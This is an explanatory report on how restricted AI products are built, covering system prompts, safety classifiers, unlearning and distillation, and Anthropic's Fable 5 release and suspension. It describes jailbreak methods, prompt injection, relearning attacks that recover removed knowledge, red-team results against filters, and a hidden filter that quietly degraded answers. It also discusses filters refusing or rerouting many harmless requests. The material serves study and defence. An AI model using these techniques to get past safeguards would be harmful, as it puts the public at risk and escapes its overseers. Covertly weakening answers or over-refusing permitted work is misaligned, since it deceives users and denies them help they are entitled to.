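# Restricted versions of AI models: adapting a flagship model compared with training a separate one

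## What is a restricted version of an AI model, and how is one made?

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for all users and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two use the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

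A restricted version of an AI model is a product for a particular audience that its developer intends to do or say less than the flagship model. Fable is one example. The flagship is the developer's main general-purpose model, from which it may make other versions. Companies often make restricted versions for children and schools, and for the general public when they think the full model is too dangerous to give to everyone.

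A company that wants a restricted version can adapt the flagship or train a separate model from scratch on material it has selected. Adapting is far cheaper, but an adapted model may keep the original's flaws beneath the changes, and the new audience could encounter them. Whether that happens depends a lot on which part of the model the company alters.

### From raw text to a product

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a neural network. During training, the model makes a guess, and an algorithm measures how wrong the guess was and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. The model's knowledge comes from these adjustments and isn't written in by hand, so the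 file has no separate section on nerve agents that someone could delete. The weights that help a model recall one chemical reaction also help it recall others.

Most of this happens in pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers first collect the text and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. Then they train the model, which Bengio and colleagues say takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes pretraining as the most resource-intensive stage in making a language model, and the one in which the model learns grammar and a range of knowledge. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. If it is given a question, it may well continue with five more, because lists of questions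 are common on the internet.

The next step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a much smaller dataset to change its behaviour. The developer can show the model examples of good answers to imitate, or let it produce answers and reward the ones that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Fine-tuning turns a base model into a polite assistant and is usually where it learns to refuse certain requests.

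Finally, the developer builds a product around the weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Two products can use the same weights and still behave quite differently, as Fable and Mythos do.

### What each method changes

The lightest method is the system prompt, which consists of instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. An operator might write that the user is ten years old and that the model should keep to schoolwork. The weights are unchanged, so the model keeps all its knowledge and habits. The restriction is text that the model receives along with the child's messages.

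A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic explained at the launch of Fable 5, an earlier release, that flagged requests went to a weaker model. Filtering also leaves the main model's weights unchanged. If the filter misses an unsafe request, the full flagship model answers it.

Fine-tuning does change the model's weights. The developer trains the flagship a little more, for instance on thousands of conversations in which an assistant answers children gently and declines adult topics. The result is a derived model, meaning one whose weights start from another model's weights or that learns from another model's outputs. Most of what the model learned in pretraining remains, because these conversations contain nothing that would overwrite its knowledge of, say, organic chemistry.

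Unlearning is a narrower kind of fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while keeping everything else. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on text about the unwanted subject, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Another trains the model on incorrect facts. Bengio and colleagues judge that unlearning can make models substantially safer, but that it also limits some good uses of the abilities it targets, and that researchers have found it hard to do robustly. Some of the targeted knowledge may also remain in the model, which is a more difficult problem.

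In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student is often smaller and doesn't need any of the teacher's weights. The developer can discard any teacher answers it doesn't want the student to copy. Distillation can also be quick. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The student learns whatever the teacher's answers contain, whether or not the developer intended it. The student is usually already pretrained, in which case it also keeps its earlier knowledge.

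The remaining method is to pretrain a separate model. The developer selects the corpus for the audience or uses data filtering, which means removing selected material before pretraining starts. The new model doesn't use the flagship's weights, but the developer will probably reuse its code, many of its text sources and its fine-tuning recipes, so the new model could independently develop a similar flaw. The web also now contains a good deal of text written by chatbots, some of which may end up in the corpus.

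Companies often combine these methods, and outsiders can't always tell which ones a product uses. In *Gemini Under 13*, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, could say only that Google's Gemini for under-13s "appears to be the adult version with some extra safety features." Researchers are working on ways to infer from the outside which model another was built from, but most customers have to rely on what the company tells them.

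### Why companies adapt instead of starting again

The difference in cost is large enough to work out on the back of an envelope. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the computing needed to train a model like this:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (here, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from two steps. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla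 Scaling Laws* (2024) still calls it "the common approximation".

In a hypothetical example, a developer pretrains a flagship model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and later fine-tunes it for schools on 100 million tokens.

- Pretraining: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

In this example, pretraining takes 100,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning. The size of the model cancels out, so this is the ratio between the amounts of text used in each. If the computing for pretraining cost $100 million, the computing for fine-tuning would cost about $1,000. The $100 million figure is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

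Distillation also takes little compute if a pretrained student already exists. The teacher only has to generate text, which requires the forward step but not the backward one. Generating 100 million tokens with the hypothetical flagship would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training a 3-billion-parameter student on them would add less than a tenth of that. Restricting a model with a system prompt requires no training.

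The ratio of 100,000 to 1 is only a rough guide. The figure for fine-tuning leaves out the work of the people who write and check the examples, and reward-based methods need more computation because the model has to produce many answers to learn from. More importantly, a separate model for children can be smaller than the flagship. Training one with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of selected text would take about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, which is roughly a thousandth of the flagship's total but still 90 times that of fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction improves smoothly as parameters, data and computing grow together, so a model with less of all three should also be less capable. A company that already owns a flagship can therefore get a more capable model with less computation by adapting it, which helps explain why adaptation is the default.

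European rules on what counts as a new model are consistent with this arithmetic. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, fine-tuning by the original developer never produces a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the invented flagship, that threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 33,000 school fine-tuning runs.

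### What "safe" can mean

Parents, security officials and researchers all ask whether a restricted version is safe, and they are often asking different things:

- What does the model tend to do with an ordinary user?
- What can a determined user make it do?
- What knowledge do its weights still hold?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes a related distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires companies to consider both.

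To check ordinary use, a tester sets up a child's account, asks the sort of questions children ask, and reads the answers. When Common Sense Media tested Gemini for under-13s, its testers found unsafe content without using any tricks. Such failures matter even if they're rare, because a popular product has an enormous number of ordinary conversations.

Determined users try jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model or its filters allow what they were meant to refuse. Bengio and colleagues list requests in Morse code, requests in languages that are scarce in the training data, and dangerous tasks that the attacker splits into innocent-looking questions across several conversations. Many leading models now resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which get a model to allow a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one request.

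Researchers measure resistance with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the forbidden result. The number means little unless it comes with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

which is 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person learns from each refusal and a model may refuse the same wording every time, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it explains how a company and its critics can both quote honest figures for the same model and sound as if they disagree. Bengio and colleagues compare developers' own figures for success within 10 attempts, for attacks known as prompt injections, which typically hide instructions in material the model reads. Across major models released between May 2024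 and August 2025 the rate fell over time but remained relatively high.

What information a model's weights contain is a further question. A model can contain instructions for culturing a pathogen and never output them, and a small model trained on no virology can still produce a cruel reply to a nine-year-old. A good result on one of these questions therefore doesn't settle the others, and which one deserves the most attention depends on the audience and how much access it has.

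### Chatting, fine-tuning and holding the weights

Most people can only send the model text, through an app or their own software, and get text back. The system prompt, filters and weights stay on the company's servers, so users can influence the model only through the wording of their requests.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the altered copy without receiving the weights. Because this training changes the weights, the customer might remove the model's refusals, on purpose or by accident. The company can still inspect the uploaded examples and keep its filters running.

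Someone who holds a model's weights has none of these constraints. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and change them. System prompts and filters are not part of the weights, so the downloader can run the model without them. Only the restrictions trained into the weights remain, and the downloader can change those with further training. The developer can't recall the copies afterwards. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same things, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

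Researchers also use retraining to find out what knowledge a restricted model still contains. In a relearning test, they fine-tune the model and measure how much training it takes to bring the removed knowledge back. If training on a few facts about a subject also brings back other facts that the examples neither contained nor implied, those other facts must still have been in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), an attack of this type recovered at least 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning for every method tested, when the knowledge came from pretraining and unlearning had left other abilities largely intact. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) recovered almost all of the removed knowledge by training on unrelated data, which could hardly have taught the models the missing subject.

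A relearning test is direct evidence of danger only where someone can retrain the model, which a pupil using a school chatbot can't do. For a product that people can only chat with, the evidence is more indirect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains that retraining attacks measure the risk from models that are open, leaked or available for fine-tuning, and may also indicate how well any model would resist prompts that nobody has thought of yet. If knowledge is still in the weights, a prompt may be able to recover it without retraining. Doshi and Stickland showed that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise a model's accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold.

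## Does a system prompt keep a model within limits?

A system prompt leaves all of a model's knowledge in place, so it restricts the model only as far as the model follows it. The best recent models follow their system prompts most of the time, even when a user asks them not to. They do so less reliably when there are many rules or the conversation is long, and a determined user can still sometimes get around the restrictions.

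### Why the model obeys at all

The model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as one sequence of tokens, usually with markers showing who wrote which part, and predicts a reply to the whole sequence. The model has no code that enforces the system prompt's priority, unlike an operating system, whose code reserves some powers for administrators. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn during training to give the system prompt priority, so they can fail to do so by accident or under attack.

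How strongly a model favours its system prompt depends on the developer. DeepSeek R1's published conversation format put the system prompt at the start without any marker to identify it, and Mu and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek hadn't made system prompts much of a priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test in which eight open-weight models were given opposite instructions, one in the system prompt and one from the user. Three models favoured the system prompt. Another three followed it less often than expected from their behaviour when both instructions were in the user's message. For those three, moving a rule into the system prompt seems to have weakened it.

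### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI published an early method for teaching this ranking. The paper distinguishes user instructions that fit the operator's from those that conflict with them. For example, a customer using an operator's car-sales chatbot may ask it to speak Spanish but may not order it to sell a car for $1.

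For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different messages and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at keeping its system prompt secret. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also refused some harmless requests.

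A newer version of the method uses a second model to try to make the first break its rules. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini rules simple enough for a short program to check, such as never revealing a PIN. The second model wrote messages meant to make it break the rules and revised them based on which ones worked. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it followed the rules. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise a model can score well by refusing everything.

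The training raised average compliance across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also improved how the model handled safety rules in its system prompt, which is more relevant to a restricted version. On difficult conversations resembling those in OpenAI's products, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model's score for user preference fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. These testers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the retrained one. Only 0.4% of individual attempts on the retrained model worked, but the testers made about 52 attempts per task. When the researchers had the same model check each answer before returning it, success fell to 7.1% of tasks.

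### How often models comply

Most users aren't paid attackers, but models can also fail when someone simply asks for something the operator has ruled out. Mu and colleagues wrote 239 tests, without technical tricks, around 14 system prompts adapted from real chatbots. In one, the system prompt limits the assistant to sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the tests, DeepSeek R1 46.9% and o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, 83.3%. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models and found that they didn't rank instructions reliably, even when the conflict was only about formatting.

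The results have since improved. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer and found that they followed the system prompt in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with a user. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3. Even at GPT 5.4's rate, a million such conflicts would produce about 17,000 failures, which is a lot for a children's product but probably tolerable for a recipe assistant.

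Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. Limits on topic and opinion held in 93.8% of cases, but a ban on using any tools held in only 53.2%. Disconnecting the search tool is therefore a more reliable way to keep a chatbot off the web than asking the model not to use it.

Wording also makes a large difference. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models kept a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when added clauses told them to ignore attempts to override it. A version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0%, but it was harder to pass because the model had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule.

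A model is less likely to follow every rule in a system prompt as the number of rules grows. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added up to 20 simple rules, each telling the model to produce certain text under certain conditions. Every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules increased, even though nobody tried to make the models break them. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, will follow all 20 only 36% of the time. The real system prompts in the study contained about five rules on average, but a cautious company writing a prompt for a children's product could easily want more.

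A system prompt can also counteract bad habits that the model picked up in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a search for such habits in Claude models, with and without the detailed system prompts that Anthropic publishes. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. This is fairly direct evidence that a flagship's flaws can remain in a version restricted only by a prompt.

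### Long conversations

All the tests in *IH-Benchmark* used a single user message, but conversations with children can go on much longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their system prompts within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text and its influence decays.

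Those are old models, but newer tests show a similar pattern. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Asking it to list its current rules before each answer made the results worse, because the lists were nearly always wrong. In *SEQUOR* (2026), compliance fell over 50-turn conversations even when there was only one rule. When rules changed during the conversation, it fell by 27% on average. Changing rules are harder to follow than a fixed system prompt, so these figures may overstate the problem for a school chatbot.

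Users can speed up the decline. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that first refused a harmful request became substantially more likely to comply if the user persisted. The study looked at refusals that came from training, so the weakness isn't limited to system prompts. One likely reason is that the model's own replies become part of the text it continues, so once it has complied with a request, the conversation contains an example of it doing so.

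Studies disagree somewhat about how severe this drift becomes. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off, and that occasional reminders lowered the level it reached. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. Operators can also keep conversations short. The support chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) receives detailed instructions only for the current phase of the session, which ends after at most 18 turns. These fixes for ordinary drift are easy to apply, so a company that relies on a system prompt has little reason to leave them out.

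### Can some prompt always get through?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training which makes an unwanted behaviour rare, without removing it, can't protect a model against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is the probability under a badly behaved part of the model, and P₊ is the probability under a well-behaved part. The number α is the badly behaved part's share before any prompt, which is tiny in a well-trained model.

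A prompt changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad part against the good part after a prompt s are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the bad part is much more likely than the good part to produce s, the second fraction can outweigh a tiny α. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from the bad part raises the logarithm of this fraction by at least β on average, where β measures how different the two parts are. The two parts therefore have equal weight after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. For Llama models, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18 and β is 5, the bad part starts with a share of about one in 66 million and reaches equal weight after 3.6 sentences.

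A system prompt makes bad behaviour less likely, but the user can counteract it with more text. Wolf and colleagues prove that the length of user prompt sufficient to defeat a system prompt grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In their experiment with Llama 2 13B, the default system prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. Early refusals also give a model some protection, because they add well-behaved text to the conversation.

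The proof treats a model as a mixture of a good part and a bad part. It assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part as the text gets longer. A nonzero chance of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee this. Any model can be written as a mixture mathematically, but it's an open question whether real models have parts that meet these conditions. For example, a model that gets a date wrong once in ten thousand answers, for no particular reason, need not contain a separate part that always gets dates wrong.

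The attacker also has to find the prompt. The proof takes it from the bad part, which nobody can isolate in a real model, so the researchers used a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The prompts they found also worked on the original Llama 2. But a strict limit on message length could block some attacks, and the theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that can withhold every answer. It also doesn't give the probability that a nine-year-old will stumble on a bad prompt, which is probably more important for a toy.

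### The teddy bear that talked about matches

In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025), which tested four toys with built-in chatbots: a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two robots. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, companies market these toys for children between 3 and 12. The bear, Kumma, came from the Singapore company FoloToy and ran on a general-purpose OpenAI model.

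*When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, recounts that Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Combs (2025) reported in The National that Kumma also gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. FlowingData (2025) reproduced a passage from the PIRG report describing one toy that introduced sexual ideas the testers hadn't mentioned. According to the passage, some toymakers had added protections, but these "can break down entirely".

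OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy changed the toy after an internal safety audit, Combs wrote. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes a PIRG follow-up in which Kumma, running on GPT-4o mini, defined the word "kink" and, after a warning that matches were for grown-ups, explained how to light one.

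PIRG tested the toys by talking to them, which can't distinguish a weak system prompt from a missing or faulty filter. Kumma's long sexual conversations are what one would expect if the model followed its instructions less as a conversation went on, but they could have had another cause. Still, GPT-4o mini passed only 64.4% of the handwritten tests by Mu and colleagues. A toymaker that relied mainly on a system prompt with that model would have been taking a large risk, especially with children too young to notice when the prompt failed.

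### When a prompt is enough

ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, is a much better use of the same method. It asks students guiding questions, gives hints and checks their understanding instead of just giving the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the feature ran on system instructions written with teachers and other education experts. OpenAI chose this approach because it let the company learn quickly from students' feedback and improve the product, "even if it results in some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked.

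This is a sensible tradeoff. Nobody yet knew the best way for a chatbot to teach, and editing a page of instructions is much easier than retraining a model whenever a teacher suggests an improvement. If the instructions fail, the student gets an answer too early, which ordinary ChatGPT would have given anyway. There was also little reason to keep the instructions secret. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried a few ways of getting the model to reveal them and got the same text each time.

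Study mode restricts only students who want it to. Students could switch it off mid-conversation, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* notes that OpenAI offered no parental control to lock it on.

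## Does a safety filter make a powerful model fit for release?

A safety filter is harder to bypass than a system prompt, because it is separate from the main model and can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. With Anthropic's recent filters, getting dangerous help from its most capable models takes a lot of time and effort. The filters have also blocked many harmless requests, and skilled testers have still got some forbidden answers past them. The model behind the filter keeps all its abilities, so the case for releasing it depends on how much dangerous help gets through and how quickly the company notices.

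### How a filter works

A company can use an input classifier to read the user's message and an output classifier to read the model's answer. The output classifier often reads the answer while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. Each classifier gives the text a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden class. If the score passes a threshold the company has set, the system refuses the request or sends it to a weaker model.

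Classifiers learn from examples, but genuine requests for help with nerve agents are rare, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic generated their examples, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They then used a language model to produce requests and answers of each kind, and automated tools to translate them, reword them and imitate the style of known jailbreaks. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, since a classifier trained only on examples about nerve agents may flag every question about pesticides. To revise the filter, the company changes the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier, without changing the main model.

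The filter's threshold has to balance missed dangerous requests against false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will stop about 5,100 requests, 98% of them harmless. If the company raises the threshold until the filter flags only 0.05% of harmless requests, false alarms drop to about 500, but the filter might catch only 90 of the dangerous requests. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less annoying, because the user still gets an answer, so the company can set a lower threshold.

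### From the first Constitutional Classifiers to the second

Sharma and colleagues tested their filter with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The filter cut the share of attempts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Human attackers did better than the synthetic ones. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its filter for a week. Four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, at least one of them using a universal jailbreak. An earlier prototype had withstood over 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

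*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and makes fewer mistakes. It reads the whole exchange instead of only the answer, as the old output classifier did, because some answers look innocent without the question. It also works in two stages. First, a tiny classifier called a probe reads the main model's activations, the numbers passing through its network as it processes the text. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go on to a larger classifier.

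This explains most of the saving. If the larger classifier uses a fifth as much compute as the main model but receives only 5% of the traffic, it adds 1% to the total. The probe adds almost no compute, because the main model calculates the activations anyway. Anthropic put the actual increase at about 1% and reported refusals on 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

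### One model with two names

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Less than three months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic sold the new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch on 9 June, describes them as two configurations with the same weights. Anthropic gave the vetted partners Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity filters lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone with the filters on.

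Without its filters, the model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials in a test on part of the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had previously offered to the public. In biology, the company's researchers were no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough.

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model into a competitor. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and the user got a notice. Developers using the model in their own software got a refusal by default. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had made them broader than it wanted in order to launch sooner.

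On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was answering in its place. Anthropic reports that, in one set of 410 attempts to build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filters flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. They missed 0.7% of the attempts even though nobody was trying to evade them, and they often flagged an attempt only after some of the work was done.

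A fourth filter, for help with building frontier AI models, was originally hidden. The original wording, reproduced in Willison (2026), said that users wouldn't see the filter and that the model would stay the same but give less effective answers. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers called it "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible. A visible filter helps attackers, who can see which requests trigger it, but a hidden one would have affected far more people than those whose requests it caught, because nobody working on AI could have told whether a poor answer was deliberate.

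### What testers found before the launch

At launch Anthropic announced that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, participants in the public part attacked Opus 4.8 behind very similar filters. They made about 100,000 attempts, from which the 1,000 hours were estimated, and two succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. Participants in the private part attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block, and Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what the results can show.

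The UK's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete long one. The institute was still testing when Fable 5 came out. It warned against using the time taken to measure the filter's strength, because the testers had to adapt their methods to the longer tasks.

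Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an existing attack to the launch filters, then got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability with those filters in place. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual filters. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. So in June 2026, a jailbreak copied from the internet would probably have failed, but an expert team with a week to work could have got some harmful help past the filters.

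### The shutdown

Fable 5 was available for three days. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The officials tried for hours on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed.

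That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everybody. According to the same post, the Amazon report described how researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

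The government saw this as a threat to national security. People familiar with the events told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached dangerous parts of the Mythos model. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access, and that "they were overly confident". An official said the administration didn't regard other companies' models as similar threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

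Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later tested weaker models on the same material. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

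Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this report gave attackers nothing new. They don't show what else the same method might have got past the filter, and officials had about a day to judge that. Still, a filter that sometimes lets through work any public model can do is a weak reason to withdraw the filtered model while the others stay on sale. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions, since Anthropic focused on how harmful the answers were and the government on whether it could rely on the filter.

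In the last week of June, the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 followed on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer filters, presumably because officials trusted limits on who could use the model more than limits on what people could ask it.

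Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

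### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on an idea it calls the safety margin. In July Anthropic explained that its classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
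- benign uses, such as debugging

Anthropic mainly wants to block the first two groups. But a threshold exactly at the edge of the second would let through every dangerous request that the classifier scored slightly too low. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, so that the filter also blocks a margin of safer requests, made up of much of the third group and some of the fourth. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. A jailbreak can get past the filter and still reach only material in the margin, and Anthropic says this is what Amazon found.

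The company also proposed a five-level scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Testers would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would get the lowest level regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that every scanner now detects. A model that could find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been a serious danger.

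This is a sensible way to measure harm, and it would have given both sides in June something specific to argue about. It also makes the same leak count for less each time a competitor releases a stronger model, so a filter's record could improve without any change to the filter.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

At launch, Fable 5 sent nearly every biology question to a weaker model, including questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic has since made the filter narrower. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, this cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists can't do much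 of their research with Fable.

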